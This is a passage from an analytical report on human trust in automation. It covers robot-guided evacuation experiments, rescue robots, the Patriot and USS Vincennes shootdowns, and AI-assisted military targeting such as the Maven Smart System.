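| **Bonus, poor robot** | 42 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| **Emergency, good robot** | 29 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| **Emergency, poor robot** | 31 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

When only a bonus was at stake, many people kept using a robot they said they did not trust. Some wrote that they were curious, and others wrote that a poor guide was better than none. In the imagined emergency, use of the robot fell nearly as much as trust in it. Robinette and colleagues concluded that a small sum of money is a poor substitute for danger, because people also care about saving time and having fun.

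The emergency also made people warier of a robot they had never seen before. About 70% chose it for the first maze, compared with 85% in the bonus experiment, and many of those who declined wrote that they did not want to trust a machine with their lives. Volunteers in the corridor experiment did not have this choice, because the study began with them following the robot.

A failure can lower trust only if people recognise it. In pilot tests, one robot searched everywhere except the place where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall just short of the exit, and participants did not understand that it was stuck. The researchers dropped both versions, which made the experiment practical but limited it to failures that most people would notice. Even so, a few participants did not realise that the robot they had followed had performed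 badly.

A second simulation was closer to the corridor experiment. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had a virtual robot lead people to a meeting room, either directly or with a detour through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. When the robot offered no apology or explanation, 71% of those it had led directly followed it to an unmarked exit, compared with 24% of those it had led on a detour.

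The researchers also tested whether a message from the robot could get people to follow it again. An apology or a promise to do better made no significant difference when the robot gave it straight after the detour. When the robot gave it during the emergency, either one raised the share who followed to about the level for the efficient robot. So did the message "This exit is closer", although the marked exit was about as near. These messages restored reliance without giving people any new evidence that the robot could find its way. Real evacuees might respond less, because the researchers analysed only people who could recall what the robot had told them, and left out the 29% who failed a comprehension check.

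### Why did people follow in the corridor?

After a detour, 24% of participants followed the robot on a screen, but all 13 followed it in the corridor. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) lists the researchers' possible explanations for the corridor result besides trust. Participants may have realised they were in no danger. They may have followed out of politeness, or because they thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. Young university students may also trust technology more than other people do.

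Participants may not have believed they were in danger. According to Wagner's slides, they rated the emergency low for realism, although their confusion scores changed noticeably. Someone who thinks the fire is fake loses nothing by following the robot. But disbelief can be only part of the explanation, because people in the simulations knew there was no fire and most of them still abandoned a robot that had taken a detour.

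Deference to the experimenters is more consistent with the difference. The volunteers in the corridor had already followed the robot once at the researchers' request, and could easily have assumed that the request still held. Participants in the online office were told in a message that they could take any path and that their pay did not depend on their choice. The corridor volunteers had no such permission, because nobody had told them there would be an emergency.

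Other experiments show that people may do what a robot asks without trusting it. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Salem and colleagues in which 27 of 40 people poured orange juice on a plant at a robot's request. People complied about as much with a faulty robot as with one that worked properly. In another study, by Booth and colleagues, a robot asked students to let it into a secure dormitory. Wagner's slides report that 13 of the 15 students who thought it might be carrying a bomb let it in anyway.

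Washburn and colleagues tested the limits of such compliance. They asked students in a university library to deliver packages by following a robot, which led them to a door with a sign warning that it was an emergency exit and that an alarm would sound. Nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited there for a minute. All three people who saw the robot nudge the door thought the robot was malfunctioning. This suggests that people do not obey every robot in every experiment, but the evidence is weak because the robot communicated only by beeping and the students were unsure what it was directing them to do.

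Another possibility is that many volunteers in the corridor never compared the robot with the marked exit. Wagner reports that few noticed the exit sign, and Washburn and colleagues report that only a third noticed the doorway they had entered through. In the virtual office, the sign was clearly visible, and 85% of the people who did not follow the robot took the nearby marked exit. People who see only one way out may take it without much confidence in the robot pointing to it.

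The robot itself may have drawn attention away from the exits. In a second part of the library study, the robot stopped beside an emergency door, and the researchers later asked participants whether they had seen the door. When the robot only beeped, participants noticed the door in 6 of 14 trials. When it also gave spoken instructions, nobody noticed the door in any of 6 trials. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, a guide robot that talks to evacuees may help them find one exit but make them less likely to notice others.

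Some volunteers probably trusted the robot too much. In surveys after the corridor experiment, they said they had trusted it because of its "emergency guide" sign and its air of authority. Lee and See distinguished this kind of trust, in a machine's stated purpose, from trust in its performance. It would explain why the robot's wrong turn on the way to a meeting room mattered so little. The volunteers could also have thought the robot had information about the fire, because it lit up when the alarm sounded.

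Being in the same room as a robot may add to this. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people who worked with real robots linked their trust to the robots' physical presence. One participant mentioned a slight error but trusted the robots most of the time because "they're in the room, physically". People who did a virtual version of the task based their trust on how reliable the robot's alerts were. This would mean that a robot's mistakes affect trust more in a virtual task than in person, as they did in the Georgia Tech studies, but the evidence comes from interviews about a different task.

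The corridor experiment is strong evidence that people will follow a guide robot, but weaker evidence that they over-trust it. Deference to the experimenter and narrowed attention could explain much of the result. In a real fire, evacuees would have no experimenter to please, but fear and smoke might narrow their attention further. A warning that the robot makes mistakes could help people who trust it too much, while people who have not seen the other exit need someone or something to point it out.

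### Later evacuation studies

A larger experiment by a team that included Wagner confirmed that most people follow a robot in person. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm during what participants thought was an ordinary study, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The 112 participants were tested alone or in groups under various conditions, and about 95% followed the robot. The surprising part of the 2016 result was that people kept following a robot they had just seen fail, and the overall figure from the 2023 study does not show whether its participants would have done the same.

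Other people's behaviour can influence whether someone follows a robot more than the robot's record does. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports a virtual experiment in which some participants saw a crowd running the opposite way from the robot's exit. It also compared a robot that led people all the way out with a series of robots that each pointed the way to the next. The table shows how many participants followed the robots.

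| What the participant had seen | One robot leads all the way | Several robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake by the robot | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | Under 12% | 3% |

When one robot led the way, its earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points, and the crowd reduced it by 30. Results from people who encounter a robot alone are therefore a poor guide to how people will behave in a full building. Going with the crowd is not always the better choice, because the crowd may know something about the fire or may be heading for a blocked exit.

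Wagner also describes an experiment by another group in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot. Across all these studies, the share who followed ranged from almost nobody to everybody, depending on the robot, the setting and what else people could see, so no single percentage describes how far evacuees trust robots.

Better experiments are hard to stage. A false emergency must be convincing to produce reliable data, but a convincing one might cause panic and injure someone. At a university, word soon spreads that the alarm is part of a study, so researchers have only a few days to finish. Wagner acknowledges that physical experiments meant to check his laboratory's simulations have had mixed results, and he hopes virtual reality will offer a compromise.

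People would also die if they ignored evacuation robots. In the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. Wagner therefore argues that an evacuation robot should look and act like an authority figure, with police-style lights and forceful gestures. But the same features could lead people to follow a robot that is wrong. To guard against this, he says that nobody should deploy such a robot until its developer has shown that it will do no harm, and that having no robot is better than having one that adds to the danger. Developers could probably never show this, because they would have to test the robot against blocked corridors, changed floor plans and fires in unexpected places.

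*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites over-trust, legal liability and ethical concerns as reasons for robots to stop guiding people in emergencies and concentrate on keeping out of their way. This would prevent people from following a robot's guidance into danger, but the robot also couldn't lead a lost person to an exit or redirect people from a blocked one.

### Robots in real disasters

Rescue robots had their first real test after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when rescuers sent them into the rubble of the World Trade Center to look for survivors and bodies. The robots kept getting stuck on the terrain or breaking down. Robin Murphy, an American computer scientist and one of the founders of rescue robotics, has spent much of her career taking robots to disasters and studying how they perform.

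An operator can usually tell when a robot has stopped moving or stopped sending video, but gets no such sign when it drives past a buried person without detecting them. Field reports are therefore likely to record mechanical breakdowns much more fully than missed victims. A robot's poor reputation may come mostly from visible faults, while its most dangerous errors go uncounted.

Murphy's case studies led David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, to propose "(Robin) Murphy's Law of Autonomy". The law is that any robot in the field will be less autonomous than its designers intended, and that this will create or worsen "a shortfall in mechanisms for coordination" with the people who have to solve the problem. For example, engineers might expect a robot to find its own way through a collapsed building, so they give the operator a map and a "go" button but no camera that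 shows its tracks. If the robot catches on a cable, the operator has to free it without seeing what is holding it.

Woods's law is a generalisation from case studies. It does not quantify the shortfall, and a simple robot in a well-mapped building could plausibly be an exception. But it identifies a reason, largely unrelated to distrust, for setting a robot aside. A team leader may believe everything a robot reports and still leave it in the truck because it takes three people to keep it running. Improving the robot's accuracy would not change that decision, but making it easier to free and steer might.

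Teams may also keep using an unreliable robot when the alternative is worse. In October 2011, operators at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant lost a robot called Quince inside a damaged reactor building after its communication cable failed. Radiation made it dangerous to send people instead, so the plant's owner later sent in improved versions of Quince. Continued use under these conditions is poor evidence of trust, as it was for the overloaded officers in Daly's experiment.

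A bad reputation can outlast the faults that caused it. Washburn and colleagues describe how the US Army sent three remotely operated armed robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers refused to take them on patrol. During earlier tests, the robots had moved unexpectedly because of a loose wire, a broken solder joint and an overheated motor. Engineers then strengthened the design, and the robots were certified as safe before deployment. The soldiers may have trusted the improved robots too little, but a patrol has good reason to demand strong proof that an armed robot will not move by itself. A rescue team might need less proof for an unarmed robot that could injure only people very close to it.

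There is too little evidence from real operations to estimate, even roughly, how often AI search drones and wildfire drones miss people or raise false alarms, or how often responders wrongly accept or reject their reports. Tests on recorded footage can measure the software's errors, but not how a tired team acts on its alerts. To measure reliance in the field, a team would have to record each alert, what the responders did about it, and what was really there, and also check a sample of the places where the drone reported nobody. Few commanders could spare people for that while survivors might still be alive elsewhere, though trained observers could do some of it afterwards from drone footage and recovery records.

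Laboratory exercises only partly fill the gap. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), each participant worked with two robots to check a building after an imaginary fire. Hidden operators controlled both robots. Participants earned points by calling a robot over to scan a QR code, and later in the trial the robots stopped responding to calls. This set-up can show how someone reacts when a robot suddenly stops helping, but not whether a search leader would believe a drone that reports an empty house, because no one's life depends on the answer and scanning a code leaves little doubt about what the robot found.

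### Operators, commanders and evacuees

Some of the evidence comes from robot operators, who are in a very different position from the corridor volunteers. An operator watches the robot's camera and controls, often sees its faults at once, and can take over. Robinette and colleagues cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which operators typically stopped using a robot's autonomous modes after it performed poorly. The corridor volunteers failed to respond this way. But operators see only the faults that show up on their screens, and one who takes over too readily may give up a system that still worked better than steering by hand.

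A team commander usually gets the robot's findings from someone else. A report that a building is empty may reach the command post without the details that would show how far to trust it, such as a dusty lens or a room the robot could not enter. The commander has to judge both the robot and the person reporting, while weighing the needs of other sites. None of the evacuation experiments tested that decision, so the behavior of the 26 volunteers in the corridor is not evidence that commanders trust robots too much.

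Evacuees may meet a robot for the first time during an emergency, and they can neither control it nor look up its record. Robinette and colleagues point out that evacuees have to choose between the robot's directions and their own intuition. A person trapped under rubble may not have that choice. Rescuers may instead need them to stay calm, answer questions or make a noise when a robot reaches them, and experiments on walking out of an office do not show whether trapped people would do so.

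Fire services can train operators and tell commanders about a robot's weaknesses before a disaster, but they cannot do the same for everyone who might be in a burning building. If a guide robot loses its map or finds its route blocked, it has to make that clear, through smoke and over the alarm, to people who have never seen it, before they follow it any further.

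## What went wrong when air-defence crews relied on automated weapons?

In 2003, US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait after their Patriot air-defence systems indicated incoming missiles. In 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing. The investigations partly support the usual view that the Patriot crews trusted their system too much, but give little support to the usual view that the *Vincennes* crew trusted theirs too little.

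### How Patriot classifies and fires

Patriot's radar detects an object and its software classifies it. The software analyses speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, among other things, according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional website. The system also sends out an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. If there is no answer, the aircraft may be an enemy or its transponder may be broken. The crew, working in a van, sees a symbol for the object's assigned category. One category is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, so a crew that sees this symbol may be the missile's target.

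Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. According to his memoir-like report *Patriot Wars* (2017), engineers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes in identification are more likely. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

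When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war confident in the automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the risks of such automation, and urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious, without success.

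### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), it was following the published speeds and heights for the return. As it began to descend, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have.

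The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display showed something heading straight for them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no answer, and fired. The missile killed the pilot and navigator of a Tornado jet.

The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, and the cockpit display might not have shown the fault. The Patriot battery could send identification requests in an encrypted mode but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They also had no wider picture of the air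 traffic, which might have shown them that a friendly aircraft was returning.

Sources differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about a minute, and FlightGlobal reports less than a minute, with up to 50 tracks to monitor. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The Cove gives three minutes, but counts from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft. The RAF board concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the software to reclassify it. But waiting could have killed the crew if the track had been a real missile.

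Sources also disagree about whether the battery fired automatically. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, whereas the Ministry of Defence describes the crew launching the missile. If the ministry is right, a person acted on the wrong classification, but if the battery was in automatic mode, the crew failed to stop it from firing. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

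### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted a second check before anything fired, since the system could not launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home, he had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns.

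Hawley's 2017 report explains how the new safeguard failed. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched to its own seeker, which found White's aircraft instead, and White was killed.

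According to a 2004 *Washington Post* report kept in the AI Incident Database, operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), an article on how software contributes to military accidents, describes how Patriot radars close to each other could create false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the batteries were not independent detectors, and their agreement was much weaker evidence of a missile than it may have seemed.

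An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What the investigators concluded

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley's 2007 report therefore gives the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft as 18%. Ding gives 25%, three incidents in 12 engagements, because he adds a case in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and its pilot fired at the battery. Patriot did not fire in that case, so 18% is the better measure of how often it fired at the wrong target. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 52%.

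The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and at least eight of the engagements succeeded. Nine of 11 engagements were correct, a rate that would justify firing every time unless shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. Trusting Patriot less in every case could therefore also have led to deaths, so the crews needed a way to identify the two false tracks.

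The board identified three shortfalls that had made this difficult. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems also shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but friendly aircraft over Iraq vastly outnumbered missiles. The Army had nonetheless trained operators to trust the software, and the board recommended giving operators more control.

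The Army Research Laboratory's investigation began after Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team found the causes went back years. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but developers had not fully corrected the problem and trainers had not taught crews about it. Developers assumed operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

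An Army inquiry criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and Patriot's culture encouraged "trusting the system without question". The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley added that the Army had reduced crews' experience and training after the 1991 war.

Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, trained its crews too little and failed to see that supervising a machine is a different job from operating one. The result was what he called the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. Patriot was not reliable enough to run alone, but its supervisors had trouble staying alert and catching up with the situation when they had to step in. Adding a person did not solve this, because in his view an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

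He did not want crews to approve every shot in all circumstances. A large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who trust the automation too little and control it too tightly.

The evidence for over-trust is mostly indirect. Hawley's team read investigation documents, interviewed people and watched training in 2004, when the outcomes of the engagements were already known. These sources show that the Army taught crews to trust the system, but they do not measure how much the crews trusted it when they fired. Hawley's 1992 paper somewhat weakens the objection that his conclusions rest on hindsight, since a technical specialist on the Army inquiry told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". But the paper gave a general warning about automation, which is easier to match to an accident than a specific forecast.

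### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. The table compares the evidence about the aircraft with what the crew believed. It draws on the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) and, for the aircraft's speed, on the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

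| | Evidence | Crew's belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Altitude** | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending |
| **Transponder** | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Mode III and Mode II, which Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| **Speed** | Slow | As fast as a fighter |
| **Route** | In a civilian air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from its centre | Unusually far from the centre for an airliner |
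| **Type** | Airbus airliner | F-14 |

The Mode II signal seems to have come from another aircraft. To keep questioning a moving aircraft, an operator had to manually move the area where the IFF equipment was listening, and the operator had left it over Bandar Abbas. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that he picked up a signal from a plane on the ground and attributed it to the one taking off. A sailor also checked the airline timetable and reported that no flight was due, but the room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone, and the flight was 27 minutes late.

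Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire on the aircraft, which was flying towards his ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before, and intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack that holiday weekend. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, an operator began reporting that it was losing altitude, and three others supported him. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first of these reports, Rogers ordered the ship to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

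Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and doubted that these errors had changed the outcome. He argued that the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" without the F-14 label, and that even a climbing aircraft could have attacked. His view deserves some caution because he was defending an officer under his authority and placing most of the blame on Iran. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing would have given Rogers one of the few signs that it might be harmless.

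### Did the crew reject correct data?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), presents the *Vincennes* as a case of harmful bias against automation. According to the report, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew did not seem to recognise the information.

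Crowe's review contradicts part of this. He wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to people. The crew therefore had no "civilian" label to reject. They accepted the misleading Mode II reading from their own equipment, and the altitudes they passed to Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. A crew that distrusted Aegis would probably not have followed it for most of the flight and then abandoned it in the last minute. Crowe called the altitude error a "misreading", and it puzzled him more than any other mistake that day.

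Ding argues that the way the Navy and its contractor, RCA, developed Aegis made such a misreading more likely. In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, pushed for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but he lost the argument. Operators therefore had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, to tell whether an aircraft was climbing during a battle. Ding blames "waterfall" development, in which engineers fix the requirements first and users try the product near the end, when it is difficult to change. According to Jaffe, the Navy's review of the software requirements included one meeting of a few hours.

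A second explanation is that the crew used an outdated track number. The Aegis computer may have replaced Flight 655's number with one from another ship and reassigned the old number to a US Navy plane that was landing on a distant aircraft carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received the altitude of a descending plane. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines this possibility using data from the official investigation. Ding also mentions a simpler explanation, that operators mistook the aircraft's decreasing distance for its altitude.

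These explanations call for different remedies. An indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending would have helped someone who was looking at the right aircraft but could not work out the trend. If the numbers had been swapped, the indicator would have reinforced the mistake by correctly showing that the other aircraft was descending. In that case, the crew would have needed an alert that the number had changed.

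Ding's reading explains the altitude error better than the idea that the crew rejected correct data does, and Crowe recommended looking at a way to display "ascending" or "descending". Ding's reading explains the rest of the case less well. Poor equipment design may have contributed to the false Mode II reading, but the gunfight, the unanswered warnings and the recent attacks would have made the aircraft look dangerous on any display. The number swap is also a reconstruction, and Jaffe's account is the recollection of someone who lost the argument.

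Ding applies the same theory to Patriot, where the evidence is stronger because tests had revealed the classification problem before the war. He doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because the faulty IFF system left them little time or information to overrule the software. That goes too far for the Tornado, since the RAF board thought a short delay in firing would probably have saved the aircraft. Training on false alarms might have taught the Patriot crew to wait.

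### How the Army and Navy used similar machines

Kahn and colleagues compared how the two services use Patriot and Aegis, which offer similar levels of automation.

| What the person does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifies each track** | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| **Oversees identification by the system** | Automatic identification mode | IFF, identification and drop-track settings |
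| **Decides whether to fire at threats the system selects** | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" |
| **Can stop the system from firing** | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" |

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On Aegis, the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track and told them that the equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the Army's rules and training favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy's favoured human decisions, and that either approach could end in disaster. They also report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. An organisation can therefore require human approval while training people to agree with the machine.

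The comparison shows that two services can use similar technology differently, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the shootdowns. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* fired, so it may reflect lessons from the disaster. The manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty, but it also says that crews who are short of time and cannot get a correct response "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew could distrust the IFF equipment and still shoot down an aircraft like the Tornado by following that rule.

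### What each service changed

As a first remedy after White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, and Hawley judged that the rule had in effect removed Patriot from combat. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, but no more missiles came, so the risk created by the restriction was never tested. Similar limits were still in place in 2017.

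The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a track (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This is safer than putting launchers on standby, because making a launcher ready no longer also gives the system permission to fire. The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications.

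In a 2006 test of revised software and a new command arrangement, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley's team had already reported that the test unit's training was failing to meet its objectives, so the test could not show how well a properly prepared crew would have used the changes. A separate demonstration of more demanding training gave positive results, but the Army mostly bought the equipment and did little to adopt the teaching method. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The changes seem to have made automatic firing less likely without making crews reliable at spotting false tracks.

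Crowe recommended that the Navy improve Aegis's displays and adopt a more formal process for designating targets. He also wanted senior officers in the combat centre to confirm important reports, such as a change in altitude, as the captain neared a decision to fire. Shootdowns are rare, so it is hard to tell whether such measures reduced errors across the fleet.

The changes made after 1988 did not end mistaken shootdowns. In December 2024, the USS *Gettysburg*, a cruiser of the same class as the *Vincennes*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that investigators blamed several mistakes in quick succession, along with hurried training and equipment faults that went back much further. A single case 36 years later cannot show that the changes failed, but it shows that a crew with far more experience of Aegis to draw on could still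 mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

### How much does trust explain?

Trust played a part in the loss of the Tornado, because a more sceptical crew might have waited. But the RAF board listed eight contributory factors, and training crews to trust Patriot was only part of one of them. The board concluded that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented both the classification and the shot. Without that reply or a wider view of the airspace, the crew had little evidence against the system's classification, and they believed that a missile was heading for them. Fear and obedience to the rules could have influenced their decision as much as confidence in the software did.

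The F/A-18 was lost after commanders had already tried to rely less on Patriot. Putting the launchers on standby limited the system's ability to fire, but it also meant that an order to get ready would restore that ability, which the tactical director did not intend. Someone who deeply distrusted Patriot could have given the same order. On the *Vincennes*, Rogers relied on his crew's reading of the Aegis data about the aircraft. More trust in Aegis would have helped only if he had checked its altitude data himself.

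Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, explain these failures less by what individual operators felt than by how automation changed their role. They catalogued automated features in 28 air-defence systems and studied four that had been involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft, including Patriot and Aegis. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them in "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Each added function may look reasonable, but together they leave operators with steadily less influence over a decision to fire. Bode and Watts fear that armed forces have come to accept this reduced role as normal.

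They propose that operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decision. The crew that fired on the Tornado did not know enough about the situation. The tactical director did not understand the system well enough to realise what his order would make it do. Both had formal authority over the weapon but lacked the knowledge to use that authority well.

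Bode and Watts chose cases that ended in disaster, so their study cannot show how often supervisors in the same position prevent one. Even with better information, an operator may not have time to use it. Hawley accepts highly automated firing against a mass missile attack, provided that experienced crews have learned when to trust the system. Bode and Watts hold that human control must remain meaningful at the moment a weapon is used, and that decisions made during development cannot replace it. An armed force may be unable to meet that standard and still defend itself against a missile that leaves only seconds to respond.

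## Did people rely too much on AI targeting in Gaza, Somalia and Iran?

The Patriot and *Vincennes* crews each had to judge one object on a screen, but targeting software can give a headquarters hundreds of possible targets in a day, and the people who approve them may know each place only from a database record. After a missile strike killed more than 150 people at an Iranian school in 2026, unnamed US officials said that some staff had trusted such software too much, but the mistake began with a record that people had failed to update. For Gaza, the main evidence comes from anonymous Israeli officers, whose account the Israeli military disputes. For Somalia, researchers cannot use the figures on strikes and deaths to separate the effect of AI from that of looser rules.

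### How Maven turns data into a target

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works.

Maven first gathers data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the video and pictures for objects and put a yellow box around each potential target. An analyst checks the label. If a user then selects the object as a target, Maven uses factors such as time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it. The user chooses one, orders the strike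 and watches the result. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, help staff search documents and find patterns among thousands of detections.

A correct detection can still lead to a wrongful strike, because detecting an object does not establish that attacking it is lawful. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a case from the 2019 US raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected the vehicle, but the people using it misjudged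 who was inside.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that planners usually choose buildings and bases in advance as "deliberate targets", from lists that the military has compiled over decades and that its lawyers examine. Reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Commanders can also order an optional check of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, but a commander decides whether to strike.

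CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up these decisions without making them less careful. Its best evidence is an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched a US targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. That shows how much work a small team could do, but it does not show how many of its targets were wrong.

Maven removes a lot of drudgery. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of all 2,000 people in the Iraq team, they did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full time. Twenty people could do at most a third as much, even if Maven collected all the data. The calculation is rough because the two figures come from different settings, but it suggests that Maven also replaces some human judgement.

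### Gaza

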